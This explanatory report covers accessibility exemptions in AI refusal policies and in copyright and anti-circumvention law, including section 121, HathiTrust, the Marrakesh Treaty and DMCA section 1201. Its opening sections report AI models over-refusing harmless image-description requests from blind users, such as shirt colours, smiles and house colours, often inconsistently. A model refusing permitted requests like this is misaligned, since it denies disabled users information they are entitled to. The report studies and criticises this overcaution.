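# Accessibility exemptions in AI safety restrictions and refusal policies

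## What is an accessibility exemption, and which AI restrictions might need one?

An accessibility exemption is a written exception that lifts a restriction for disabled people, or people acting on their behalf, for a stated purpose. Copyright law contains several, including one that lets a library for the blind turn a novel into braille without asking the publisher. Some of the restrictions that AI companies place on their models withhold information from blind people that sighted people get by looking. For example, if a blind man photographs a group of friends at dinner and asks an AI model which of them are smiling, the model might reply that it cannot discuss people's appearance.

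Blind people have met refusals much like the one in the dinner example. In *Big flaw with Meta AI and the glasses*, a post on the AppleVis forum for blind users of Apple products, Perez (2024) described three months with Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses. He could photograph himself in a mirror and get a brief description, but when he asked for a detail such as the colour of his shirt, the AI refused. One common reply was "I can't help with requests to identify people or discuss their appearance". The AI sometimes gave a stock refusal even when he asked about the colour of the houses in his neighbourhood, a clear case of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request.

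Most AI restrictions raise no question of accessibility. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, blind and sighted users lose the same information, and neither could have got it by looking. The refusal about smiles is different because a sighted user can look at the photograph instead. A commenter under Perez's post, an author who signed as Oliver, proposed on that basis that an AI description should include only what an average person could see. By that test, a description can cover expressions, hair and clothing but not a stranger's name, which nobody can tell from a face. The test is less clear for friends, whom a sighted person recognises at once, which is one reason identifying faces is a harder case than describing them.

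### The six parts of an exemption

Section 121 of the copyright title in the U.S. Code, *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2024), is a working example of an exemption. Anyone who drafts an exemption for AI will have to settle the same six things its drafters did.

1. Who qualifies. Section 121 serves "eligible persons", and the U.S. Code defines them by what they cannot do. The term covers people whose disability keeps them from reading print about as well as others, and also people who physically cannot hold a book or move their eyes well enough to read. For the dinner photograph, a drafter would have to choose between blind people alone and some wider group, which might include sighted people who have trouble recognising faces.

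2. What act the exemption allows. Here it is making and distributing accessible copies (versions such as braille or audio that an eligible person can use) of published literary works and of published music in written form. Films and paintings fall outside it. An AI exemption might allow a model to describe expressions and clothes and stop there, or it might go on to estimates of age, or to names.

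3. Who may act for the person. Section 121 gives its permission to an "authorized entity", an organisation that may make and distribute the copies. An AI exemption could give permission to the company that trained the model, to a company that runs an app for blind people, or to the user directly.

4. On what conditions. The copies must be exclusively for the use of eligible persons. Each one must also carry a notice that further copying in an ordinary format would infringe, along with the copyright owner's name and the original publication date, according to the plain-language summary in PolicyRisk's *Limitations on Exclusive Rights*. Conditions on an AI exemption would mostly protect bystanders, the people who appear in an image without having asked to be in it. One condition might forbid the company to keep the picture.

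5. How a person shows eligibility. Section 121 describes the qualifying disabilities but prescribes no certificate, so the work of checking falls to the authorized entity. An AI company could accept self-declaration, meaning the user's own statement with no further proof. Or it could ask for a digital credential, a signed electronic statement of a fact about a person that a service can check.

6. When the exemption expires. Section 121 has no end date. By contrast, the exemptions that the Librarian of Congress grants from the ban on breaking digital locks (technical measures that control access to a work) last three years, and then someone has to win a renewal. AI adds a peculiar way to expire. Companies replace their models often, and an exemption that exists only in one model's training could vanish with the next release without anyone having decided to end it.

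### Exemption and accommodation

An exemption is set in advance for a whole group, while an accommodation is an adjustment that someone makes for one person in one situation, usually because that person asked. *General comment no. 2* (2014), from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, draws a similar distinction between two duties in disability law. Providers owe accessibility to groups before anyone requests it. They owe reasonable accommodation to an individual from the moment that person needs it, for instance at work or at school. A provider can refuse an accommodation that would impose an undue burden, but it cannot use cost as a reason for failing to provide accessibility.

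An exemption resembles accessibility in its timing, but it only gives permission, while accessibility is a duty. Section 121 lets an organisation produce a braille edition but doesn't require anyone to do so. Similarly, an exemption in an AI law would let a company describe faces, but a cautious company could still decline. An exemption in a company's own refusal policy, the rules, training and filters that determine which requests its model declines, is different. The company controls both the restriction and the model, so a well-made exception changes the answer the user gets.

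Accommodation on request works in an examination or an office, where there is somebody to ask and time to wait, but it works poorly for a camera. Another user in Perez's thread, Emre Teo, raised the matter with Meta in April 2024, and the company phoned back to ask for examples. In May, Teo posted a written reply in which Meta promised that engineers were working on the glasses and advised watching for updates that month. Even a prompt and generous reply like this comes too late to help a user during dinner.

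Still, accommodation can help people the drafter of an exemption didn't think of. Someone with a rare condition that affects how they read facial expressions may not meet any definition of blindness but still have the same problem as the blind man at dinner. A person who hears the request can recognize this even if the condition isn't on a written list.

Universal design could also make both unnecessary. The UN disability convention, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, defines the term as making things usable by everyone, as far as possible, without adaptation. In the photograph example, the model would tell any user which people are smiling.

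### Where an AI restriction sits

An exemption has to apply where the restriction operates, and an AI restriction can operate in five places. The developer is the company that makes the model, and an operator is a company that builds a product on it. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* describes one such pair. OpenAI developed GPT-4, and Be My Eyes, a Danish start-up that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, used it to build an assistant that describes pictures.

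A developer first trains its model to decline certain requests, which creates a tendency in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Every user gets the same weights, so the model can respond to a user's blindness only if something in the conversation reveals it, and even then the effect is uncertain. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks each in late 2024. The researchers added no restrictions, and their opening prompt, which stayed in the conversation, asked for information useful to a blind or low-vision person. The model still abstained on 59 of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, often when private text or people's appearance was involved.

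The refusals were also inconsistent. The app refused one participant several times when she asked about gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance without trouble. It read out one man's letter about his salary in full but refused to give another man similar details from his post. It answered a request about a man's appearance after the user accidentally garbled it. All the participants were blind or had low vision, so eligibility cannot explain these differences, which probably came from the wording of the requests and the composition of the pictures. Outsiders cannot tell whether training or a hidden filter on OpenAI's side caused a given refusal, and newer models may be more responsive to a prompt that mentions blindness.

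The developer's written policy is meant for people to read, with usage rules for customers and guidance for the staff who shape the model. Like a statute, it can make an exception for blind users in one sentence. But that sentence won't help the man at dinner until someone trains the model to follow it or adjusts the other systems to match.

That machinery includes filters, separate programs that inspect or alter a model's inputs or outputs. In 2023 some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot uploaded pictures and got the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat", as the Deccan Herald reported in *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. If a filter blurs a face before the model receives the picture, the model can't describe the face, even if the user explains that he is blind. Such a filter treats all users alike unless the company gives it information about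 the account.

Operators have more information to act on. An operator sends its own instructions to the model along with the user's picture, and these can change the answer considerably. The American Foundation for the Blind's *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024) found that Be My Eyes and Microsoft's Seeing AI, another app for blind people, returned very different descriptions although both used GPT-4. The reviewer also tried an add-on for NVDA, a screen reader (software that speaks what is on a computer screen). The add-on let users edit the instructions themselves and pay for the model through their own accounts.

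An operator that serves blind people can tell the model so in every request. This only roughly indicates who is asking, since the sighted volunteers of Be My Eyes use the same app. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues want operators to instruct models to warn about sensitive content without blocking access to it. A company that sells a general product, such as Meta's glasses, knows less about who is asking. One blind owner of the glasses proposed an accessibility category in the settings where users could turn on fuller descriptions, which amounts to self-declaration.

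The last place to write an exemption is the law. Illinois and European countries require a company to get people's consent before it uses their biometric information, such as a faceprint, the Deccan Herald noted in the same report. A legislature can include an explicit exemption for disabled people in such a law. But legislators can't check who is using a phone, and the law's effect on users depends on how companies interpret their obligations. A company that is unsure whether describing a smile counts as biometric processing may switch the feature off for everyone in the state.

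Several of these restrictions can apply at once, and the strictest one prevails. When blind testers lost face descriptions in 2023, the operator, Be My Eyes, supported them, but it explained in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's engine could blur faces or leave them out. An exemption in the operator's instructions would not have restored the descriptions while the blurring remained.

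### How many people, and which disabilities

*An analysis of the global, regional, and national burden of blindness* estimates that about 43 million people were blind in 2020 and another 295 million had moderate to severe vision impairment. *Global trends and disparities in burden of blindness and vision loss* explains that blindness in these statistics means vision worse than 3/60, so the person sees less at three metres than a normal eye sees at sixty. Moderate impairment begins below 6/18. Many people in the moderate group could find the smiles in a photograph by enlarging it, so the number who would need the description is between 43 million and 338 million.

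Some estimates are larger because they count milder conditions. Statista's *Expected number of people with vision loss globally* reaches 1.1 billion for 2020 by including 258 million people with mild vision loss and 510 million with near vision loss, which reading glasses can usually correct. *Global, regional, and national trends in blindness and vision loss, 1990–2021* gives 1.35 billion for 2021, about 17% of the world's population. The WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) gives the broadest figure, at least 2.2 billion people with a near or distance vision impairment. An exemption based on that definition would cover more than a quarter of the world's population, too many for it to work as an exemption. The WHO also reports that most people with vision impairment are over 50. Many of them lost their sight late in life and may have no document that records it.

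Far fewer people use AI to describe pictures, but those people use it heavily. In a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 79% of blind and low-vision participants used AI descriptions (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026, *Innovation for Access*). Of these 290 users, 78% had photographs described and 51% used the descriptions at least daily. People who answer a survey about AI may well use it more than others.

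People with other disabilities may need exemptions from other restrictions. If captioning software masks a swear word, deaf viewers miss a word that hearing viewers can hear. One deaf or hard-of-hearing participant in the survey asked for uncensored captions even in media that children might watch. People who cannot speak may use a device with a synthetic voice. Of the 27 such users in the survey, 22% felt that their voice did not represent them at all, and a broad ban on imitating real voices could stop someone from recreating the voice they had before an illness. Someone with dyslexia may need a model to read a text aloud word for word, which a rule against reproducing copyrighted text could prevent. A person who cannot use a mouse may want an AI agent to operate a website for them, but a captcha, a test designed to keep automated software out, could block the agent.

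## How does copyright law let people make accessible copies without permission?

Copyright lets an author control who copies a book or turns it into an audiobook, so a library would ordinarily need the publisher's consent to record a novel for blind readers. In the United States, Congress removed that need in 1996 with the Chafee Amendment, which created section 121, the exemption whose six parts this report used above as a model. Most disputes about section 121 depend on how a single phrase is interpreted.

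### What the Chafee Amendment permits

Under the U.S. Code, any blind person is an eligible person. Someone with low vision or a reading disability qualifies only if the condition "cannot be improved" to roughly normal visual function, so a short-sighted person whose glasses solve the problem does not qualify. This requirement does not apply to qualifying physical disabilities, such as being unable to hold a book. Deafness does not qualify, so a university that wants to caption a lecture for a deaf student needs another legal basis.

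An authorized entity must be a nonprofit organisation or a government agency, and it must have "a primary mission" to provide specialised services for the training, education, reading or information needs of disabled people. A braille library plainly has such a mission, but it is less obvious that a university does, since universities have many missions. Section 121 covers only these organisations, so it does not protect a man who scans a novel at home for his blind sister.

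The exemption does not cover standardised and secure tests. It also excludes computer programs, except for the ordinary text they display to users. Until 2018, the only permitted formats were braille, audio and digital text. Now any format counts if it lets an eligible person read "as feasibly and comfortably" as someone without the disability, so Congress does not have to update the law for each new technology.

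Section 121 does not make the entity pay the publisher, notify it, or check whether an accessible edition is already on sale.

### What *HathiTrust* adds to the statute

A lawsuit over scanned books raised the question of a university's primary mission. From 2004, several American universities let Google scan their libraries, and an organisation called HathiTrust pooled the scans, which eventually covered more than ten million works. Anyone could search them for a word and see which pages it was on. Patrons with a certified print disability (one that prevents them from reading print effectively) could open the full text, though at first only the University of Michigan offered this. Twenty authors and authors' associations sued. The National Federation of the Blind and three print-disabled students joined the case to defend the service.

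The trial judge sided with the libraries, holding that the copies were fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying after a court weighs four factors. He also reasoned that because the Americans with Disabilities Act obliges university libraries to serve print-disabled readers, each library has the primary mission that section 121 requires.

In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit upheld the fair use finding but replaced much of the reasoning. The trial judge had called the accessible copies "transformative", meaning that they gave the books a new purpose. The appeal judges disagreed because authors write books to be read, and a blind reader uses an accessible copy for that same purpose. A translation also brings a book to people who could not read it before, yet a translator still needs permission.

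The judges then went through the four factors:

- Purpose. Access for print-disabled readers is a valid purpose even though it isn't transformative. The Supreme Court had already treated copying for a blind person as fair use, relying on a House committee report from 1976, and later disability laws pointed the same way.
- Nature of the work. This counted against the libraries, because the collection included the creative works that copyright exists to protect, but courts seldom give the factor much weight.
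- Amount copied. The libraries kept whole books, both as text and as page images. The judges accepted this because text files lose charts and diagrams, and many legally blind people can read an enlarged page image.
- Effect on the market. There was hardly a market to harm. The authors themselves acknowledged that writers commonly forgo royalties on editions for the blind.

The court left section 121 undecided in a footnote because it had already found fair use. No appellate ruling therefore supports the trial judge's generous reading of "a primary mission."

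Fair use is not limited to approved organisations, so a university that doubts its status under section 121 has a second defence. It is not limited to particular disabilities either, and the Association of Research Libraries, which represents 127 libraries in the United States and Canada, thinks the court's reasoning would also cover copies for students with hearing disabilities. But the ruling binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the last factor may not always favour accessible copies. If publishers start selling good accessible editions of most books, a court could find a market worth protecting. Fair use therefore includes something like the commercial availability test that section 121 lacks.

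### The Marrakesh Treaty

National exemptions applied only within each country, so a charity in Spain could record a novel but have no clear right to send the recording to Argentina, where another charity might spend its budget recording the same novel. The World Blind Union, an international federation of blind people's organisations, estimated that in 2013 only 7% of published books were accessible in developed countries and less than 1% in developing ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025).

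In June of that year, a diplomatic conference in Marrakesh adopted a treaty to address both the shortage of accessible copies and the limits on sending them across borders. The text, published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, requires each member country to create a copyright exception for accessible copies. Each country must also let authorized entities send those copies to authorized entities or eligible people in other member countries. If a country lets someone make an accessible copy, it must also let that person import one. The treaty took effect in September 2016, and the European Commission counted 119 ratifications by late 2025.

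The treaty defines an eligible person (a "beneficiary person") using the same three categories as section 121. In an agreed statement, a note on how to read the text, the negotiators clarified that "cannot be improved" does not require someone to have tried every possible diagnosis and treatment. Without that statement, a library might have had to ask whether a reader had considered treatments such as surgery.

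Countries may write the exception as they like, but the treaty offers a template. It requires an authorized entity to have lawful access to the work, change only what accessibility requires, supply copies only to eligible people, and work on a nonprofit basis. It also lets an eligible person, or a caregiver, make a copy for the eligible person's own use, for example by scanning a novel.

An optional clause lets a country limit its exception to works that eligible persons cannot buy "in the particular accessible format" on reasonable terms in that market. A country that adopts this commercial availability test must notify WIPO. The test applies to each format separately, so an audiobook on sale does not stop a library from making a braille edition. It is harder to apply than it first appears, because a librarian must find out for every title what is on sale, whether the format is the right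 one and whether the price is reasonable.

The treaty requires countries to make sure that laws against circumventing digital locks do not keep eligible persons from using the exception, but it lets each country choose how. The United States relies mainly on temporary exemptions, which the next section describes. Authorized entities may also put locks on their own accessible copies.

### What the opponents won

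Publishers' associations and the American film industry led the opposition to the treaty. Publishers preferred voluntary licences. The film studios worried less about braille than about the precedent of setting minimum exceptions for users, since earlier copyright treaties had set minimum rights for owners. The United States and the European Union at first favoured non-binding instruments over a treaty.

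These opponents won several concessions in the treaty. It covers text, musical notation and related illustrations, and an agreed statement adds audiobooks, but it excludes films. Countries can make authorized entities pay for their copies. Article 11 restates the "three-step test" four times, once for each of the older treaty provisions that contain it. Under that test, an exception must be limited to certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A country that has not joined the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 must accept a version of the test before it can let its authorized entities send copies abroad.

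Supporters mainly replied that the shortage had persisted even though publishers had always been free to grant licences. They got a binding treaty and kept the commercial availability test out of its article on exports, so the sender does not have to research a foreign book market, though the receiving country can still apply the test to imports. On some points neither side gave way. Under one agreed statement, a commercial availability requirement "does not prejudge" whether an exception passes the three-step test, so publishers can still argue that an exception without the requirement fails, and libraries can still dispute this.

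I don't think the result was a defeat for either side. The film studios got their own works excluded, and most of the publishers' other gains are options that governments can decline. The European Union later declined the most important one.

### How the United States and the European Union carried it out

The United States needed few changes to its law because section 121 already met most of the treaty's domestic requirements. According to *Senate Report 115-261*, the implementing bill came out of negotiations that included the copyright industries and public interest groups. Congress passed it in 2018. The act added printed music to section 121 and deleted the word "nondramatic", which had excluded plays. It also added the treaty's definition of an eligible person to the statute.

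The larger change was a new section of the U.S. Code, 121A, which lets an American authorized entity export accessible copies to an authorized entity or an eligible person in any treaty country, provided it has no reason to think that anyone else will use them. Section 121A also covers imports. It explicitly does not limit other activities that copyright law permits, so fair use still applies.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/1564 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) departs further from the treaty's minimum, mostly in favour of readers. It applies the words "cannot be improved" only to visual impairments, so a dyslexic reader who still reads print substantially less well than others qualifies even if further treatment might help. Eligible persons and their helpers can make copies themselves. Unlike Section 121, the directive prevents contracts from overriding the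 exception, so a term in a publisher's licence that forbids conversion to braille has no effect.

The directive also rules out the commercial availability test. Its preamble forbids member states to require "prior verification" that no accessible edition is on sale, because libraries and readers need legal certainty. But the European Commission found that Italian law still appears to deny authorized entities the exception when an accessible version is on the market, and one French organisation could not tell whether it had to check for one.

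Denmark used to require such a check but replaced it with an incentive. Publishers now receive more compensation for a work if it is already accessible and they share the digital file with the authorized entities. This seems better than the check because it rewards publishers for making accessible editions, and a librarian who misjudges the market doesn't break the law.

In return for these freedoms, authorized entities that distribute copies must supply them only to eligible persons and other authorized entities, discourage unauthorised copying, keep records of how they handle works and publish an account of how they comply. A publisher can ask an entity for a list of the titles it holds and the names of the organisations it has exchanged copies with. The European Union left the details to each entity, which "establishes and follows its own practices".

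Compensation remains the most contentious issue. Member states may make authorized entities pay rights holders, but they may not charge readers or foreign entities, and no payment should be due where the harm is minimal. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden have compensation schemes. The sums range from about €27,000 in Germany to €1.7 million in Denmark, according to the European Commission's *Review of the Marrakesh Directive 2017/1564 and Marrakesh Regulation 2017/1563* (2025). Rights holders want the payments to reflect how much people use the copies. Groups representing disabled readers respond that charities should not have to pay for doing work that publishers should have done. The European Blind Union (2026) regretted that the Commission had not followed a UN committee's recommendation to delete the compensation clause.

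### Whether it has worked

The supply of accessible titles has grown in Europe since the directive took effect. In a sample of 26 authorized entities from 18 member states, the number of accessible titles rose by 51% between 2018 and 2023, and registered users rose by 39% in a nearly identical sample. Loans grew by only 16% between 2018 and 2022. The European Commission suggests that some readers may not know about the new titles or cannot find the format they need. The share of titles from abroad in the catalogues rose from 12.7% to 16.3%.

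None of this proves that the law caused the growth. All the member states had some exception for disabled people before 2018, and nobody collected proper baseline data. The authorized entities say shortages of money, staff and technology explain most of what they cannot do, and the differences between countries support this. In 2023 the main entities served about 42 users per thousand inhabitants in Denmark and 0.1 per thousand in Poland, under the same directive. Denmark also pays the most compensation, so payments evidently don't have to cripple a well-funded service, though they may hurt one that depends on donations.

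Limited evidence suggests that the directive has not significantly harmed publishers. Under the directive, member states may report a significant negative effect on the commercial supply of accessible books, but by December 2025 none had submitted evidence of one. Most of the organisations consulted saw no such effect, and the European Writers' Council credited the rules with bringing publishers and authorized entities into closer contact. However, the Commission's contractors noted that comprehensive data on the accessible book market do not exist, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

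The argument is likely to return because, since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required e-books on the EU market to be accessible, with exemptions for very small firms and for cases where compliance would be a disproportionate burden. Rights holders argue that this makes it more important that the exception not interfere with normal sales. The European Commission replied that an accessible e-book does not help someone who needs braille or large print, and that a duty to check the market would still leave libraries unsure of their legal position. It proposed no amendments.

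### A textbook for a student in Spain

Suppose a university in Ohio assigns a chemistry textbook, and a blind student is taking the course from her home in Madrid. The disability office wants to send her a file that her screen reader can handle. Spain is a treaty country, and the European Commission explains that a separate EU regulation lets people there exchange accessible copies with treaty countries outside the EU.

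| Step | What permits it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The university gets the book | An ordinary purchase or licence | An e-book may have a digital lock, which calls for a separate exemption. The licence may forbid conversion. |
| Staff convert it | Section 121, or fair use as in *HathiTrust* | The university may not have "a primary mission" to serve disabled people. A secure test bank that comes with the book falls outside section 121. |
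| Staff add the required notices and release the file to her alone | Section 121 | A lecturer posts the file for the whole class. |
| The university sends it to Madrid | Section 121A, either directly to her or through a Spanish authorized entity | Section 121A protects only authorized entities. If she moved to a country outside the treaty, it would not apply. |
| She receives it | The EU regulation, which carries out the treaty's import rule | Nothing obvious in Spain. In a country with a commercial availability test, an accessible edition on sale could block the import. |

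The weakest point in the university's position is whether its disability office is an authorized entity, which affects both the conversion and the export. If it is not, fair use probably covers the conversion. Fair use is a less certain defence for the export, because *HathiTrust* concerned patrons of an American library and the court had no reason to consider readers abroad. A cautious university could ask an established library for the blind to make and send the file.

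Sending the file directly to readers is useful when no organisation in their country can distribute it. One French authorized entity told the Commission's contractors that it sends copies straight to readers in African countries because organisations there lack the infrastructure to pass them on.

The student could also lose the semester without anyone breaking or misreading the law. The Association of Research Libraries reports that almost no library has the staff to convert works in large volumes or promptly. Some publishers demand proof of payment before they will supply an accessible version. Others attach misleading warnings to the files, so campus staff ask for permission they don't legally need. The exemption lets the university do the conversion but doesn't provide money or a usable file from the publisher.

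### Trusting an intermediary

Under section 121, the treaty and the directive, the exemption mostly depends on whether an organisation qualifies, rather than on whether a particular reader needs a particular book and cannot buy it. A library for the blind that qualifies can convert a thousand books without seeking approval for any of them. Under the treaty and the directive, it is expected in return to check its readers, limit distribution and keep records.

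Under fair use, by contrast, a judge decides whether a particular kind of copying was legal after it has happened. This can protect uses that no legislature thought of, but a librarian cannot be sure of the answer beforehand. A commercial availability test, which allows a copy only if no accessible edition is on sale, would also require libraries to judge each title separately. This is the best reason for the EU's refusal to allow the test, because a library that risks a lawsuit whenever it misreads the market will convert fewer books.

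Supervision is fairly light. Authorized entities report periodically to the authorities in Spain, France, Finland, Italy and Slovakia, while Belgium and Germany make occasional checks. Ireland could not give the European Commission any information because it did not know which authorized entities were operating there. In the United States, section 121A gives federal agencies no power to regulate exchanges made under it, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §121A*. Some authorized entities ask for proof of disability to establish eligibility, while others accept self-declaration.

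Rights holders want closer scrutiny, especially of audiobooks and e-books that anyone could enjoy. Disability organisations object that some countries admit only entities on an approved list, which they consider contrary to the treaty. Their view has some support in an agreed statement that the treaty's article on cooperation does not imply mandatory registration.

A for-profit company cannot be an authorized entity in the United States, because the definition covers only nonprofit organisations and government agencies. The treaty and the directive are slightly broader. Both include any entity that a government authorises or recognises to provide reading or information access "on a non-profit basis". Because that phrase describes the service rather than the company, a government could arguably recognise a commercial firm that runs a free service for blind readers at no profit. The directive's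 preamble makes this less likely, since its examples are libraries, educational establishments and "other non-profit organisations".

The nonprofit requirement is the part of the copyright model that transfers worst to an AI exemption. Meta and most of the other organisations that could describe a photograph to a blind user are for-profit businesses, so the American definition would exclude them. The requirement is useful in copyright law because an organisation that cannot profit from accessible copies has less reason to give them to everyone. Anyone drafting an AI exemption without it would need some other reason to trust the company.

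## How does the ban on breaking digital locks make room for blind readers?

Even if the university in Ohio has the right to convert its chemistry textbook, it could break the law by doing so. If the book is an e-book with a digital lock, staff must first remove the lock, which section 1201 of US copyright law forbids. Congress added section 1201 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, largely because publishers and film studios feared that one unlocked file could spread across the internet. The Librarian of Congress can lift the ban for particular uses, but only for three years at a time. Blind readers have had such an exemption since 2003, but their organisations have had to request it again in every cycle.

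### A lawful use behind an unlawful step

Circumvention, or breaking a digital lock to get into a work, can be illegal even if what the person then does with the work doesn't infringe copyright. Suppose a blind woman buys a novel as an e-book and wants her screen reader to speak it. Listening to the book at home doesn't infringe copyright. But if the file opens only in the shop's own app, and that app can't read it aloud, she has to decrypt the file, and a court could award the publisher between $200 and $2,500 for that act alone.

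Fair use may not protect a blind reader who breaks a digital lock, because it is a defence to infringement and the publisher would be suing over the lock. American appeal courts disagree about whether the ban applies when there is no link to infringement. In a 2004 case about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit held that section 1201 bans circumvention only when it has some reasonable connection to infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that reading in a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. A reader who wants to be sure she is acting legally therefore needs an exemption.

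### The Kindle that could read aloud

In February 2009 Amazon released the Kindle 2, an e-book reader that could read any book aloud in a synthetic voice. The Authors Guild, a writers' association that later sued HathiTrust, objected that publishers sell audio rights separately and that Amazon had not bought them. "They don't have the right to read a book out loud," its executive director, Paul Aiken, told the *Wall Street Journal*. Amazon replied that the function was legal because it neither copied nor performed the book. But within weeks of the launch, Amazon agreed to let rights holders turn the voice off for individual titles, and Random House was among the publishers that did.

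No court ever ruled on the Guild's argument. It didn't need to win in court, because Amazon's software could enforce the publishers' wishes whether or not copyright law supported them. A blind customer could pay the full price for a novel and get a silent file, and the Kindle's encryption stopped her from opening that file in another program that would speak. (The Kindle 2's menus did not speak either, so she needed sighted help even to turn the voice on.)

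The Guild said it had no quarrel with blind readers and suggested that they could register to have the voice restored. This was in effect an accessibility exemption that required proof of eligibility. The Reading Rights Coalition, a group of organisations for people with print disabilities, rejected the offer and picketed the Guild's New York office in April 2009. Its members objected to having to prove a disability before they could hear a book they had paid for read aloud. They wanted Amazon to leave the voice on for everyone.

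### How the Librarian grants an exemption

The process starts with a petition to the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. The Office groups the petitions into classes, takes three rounds of written comments (from supporters, from opponents, then from supporters in reply) and holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then recommends which exemptions to grant and drafts their wording, and the Librarian of Congress issues the rule. For the 2024 rule, the Office received about 50 submissions on the proposed classes and held three days of hearings, according to its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024).

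Supporters of an exemption must prove that the use they want would be lawful if it didn't require breaking the lock, and that the ban is hindering that use or probably will within the next three years. The Librarian also weighs factors listed in the statute, including the ban's effect on teaching, scholarship and research, and the effect of circumvention on the market for the works (Federal Register, 2018).

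Until the 2018 cycle, supporters of an exemption had to prove their case from scratch every three years, even if nothing had changed. Now they can file a short form stating that the need continues, and the Register will recommend renewal unless someone raises what the Office calls meaningful opposition. The short form only renews an exemption as it stands, so anyone who wants to widen one has to go through the full process.

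### The e-book exemption since 2003

The first exemptions, issued in 2000, included none specifically for blind readers. The 2003 rule added one for e-books, but it applied only if "all existing ebook editions" of a title had locks that blocked both the read-aloud function and screen readers. Those editions included any digital text from an authorized entity, so a single accessible copy in a charity's collection could disqualify the title, even if that copy was not for sale. In 2006 the Librarian changed "and" to "or", so a lock that blocked either one was enough.

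The exemption nearly ended in the next cycle. A new rule was due in October 2009, but the Librarian, James Billington, extended the old exemptions and did not issue it until July 2010. The Register, Marybeth Peters, recommended against renewal because she thought the supporters had not proved their case. They had brought little evidence about which titles lacked an accessible edition. Billington overruled her. He conceded that the facts were "less than ideal", but thought the record described real problems, such as screen readers that worked on some devices and failed on others. Nobody had opposed the exemption either.

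Peters probably interpreted the burden of proof more accurately, but Billington reached the better result. Meeting Peters's standard would have required a charity to check, title by title, which editions were on sale and whether each worked with a screen reader, and then to repeat the work three years later.

In 2012 the Librarian dropped the condition about other editions. Under the old wording, if one company's device could read a book aloud, a reader who owned another company's device could not break the lock on her copy. The new rule covered any reader whose own copy had a lock that got in her way, but it added a condition that the rights holder receive the price of the mainstream copy. This is arguably better for publishers than the old test, because every reader who breaks a lock has first paid for a book.

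The 2015 and 2018 rules kept this wording almost unchanged. In 2021 the Librarian widened the exemption to match the 2018 changes to section 121. It now covers printed music, uses section 121's definition of an eligible person and lets authorized entities unlock plays. Between 2018 and 2021, a library could lawfully make a braille edition of a play but had no exemption for unlocking the e-book. The 2024 rule renewed the 2021 wording.

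### What the current rule requires

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* contains the exemption now in force. It covers literary works and printed music "distributed electronically", and its conditions serve different purposes.

The exemption covers only locks that "prevent the enabling of read-aloud functionality or interfere with screen readers" or other assistive technologies. The last category is broad, so a deafblind customer may break the lock if a shop's app reads a novel aloud but does not send the text to her braille display.

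An eligible person must have obtained the copy lawfully, and the rights owner must receive, "as appropriate", the "market price of an inaccessible copy". Buying the e-book in the ordinary way satisfies both conditions. The words "as appropriate" presumably allow for books that the public can get free. Because the price is that of the ordinary edition, a publisher cannot charge blind readers more.

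An authorized entity can also break the lock if it obtains the work lawfully and uses it as section 121 allows. The payment condition does not apply to authorized entities.

Finally, the whole rule protects only noninfringing uses. A reader who unlocks a novel and posts it online infringes copyright and also loses the exemption. The rule doesn't say how to prove a disability. In practice, the question would come up only if a publisher sued, and then the reader would have to show that she qualified.

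### Captions and audio description

The exemption for films is separate from the one for e-books, and the Librarian first granted it in 2018. It lets schools, colleges and universities break the lock on a DVD, Blu-ray disc or streamed film to add captions or audio description (narration of what is on the screen). Only a disability services office, or another unit responsible for accessibility, may use it. It does not cover a deaf person who wants to caption a film at home, or a public library acting for its patrons.

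The office must first check the market, and the rule applies only if it finds, "after a reasonable effort", that it cannot get a good enough accessible version at a fair market price or in time. Suppose a deaf student has joined a class where the lecturer plans to show a documentary next week. If the distributor's captioned edition would take a month to arrive, the office can make its own. It can also do so if the existing captions are full of errors, since the rule requires a version "substantially free of errors" that would get in the student's way.

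This test is much less strict than a flat ban on copying anything already for sale. The office has to make a reasonable effort and a reasonable judgment, so it is still protected if it searches carefully and misses an edition. A commercial availability test in this form removes much of the legal risk that led the European Union to reject such tests, though the office still has to do the search.

The 2018 version of the exemption covered only an accommodation that a student needed under disability law, so in practice the office had to wait for a student to ask. The 2021 version requires only a reasonable belief that the institution will use the film for "a specific future activity", so the office can make the film accessible in advance. It also covers faculty and staff and lets the office keep and reuse the captioned copy. The office must store its copies in a way meant to prevent them from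 spreading.

*Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (Association on Higher Education and Disability and Library Copyright Alliance, 2026) reports that disability services staff caption and describe films for thousands of students, but it gives no figure for how often they have to break a digital lock to do so.

### Permission without tools

The e-book exemption has a serious defect: it does not lift Section 1201's second ban, on "trafficking", which covers making, importing or supplying products and services designed for circumvention. The Librarian "has no authority to adopt exemptions" from this ban, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021).

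A blind woman may therefore break the lock on her novel, but no company or charity may sell or give her a program that breaks it. The ban on supplying such programs also covers services, so a local shop that offered to unlock the file for her would be taking a risk. It covers making the programs too, so it is doubtful whether she could safely write one herself.

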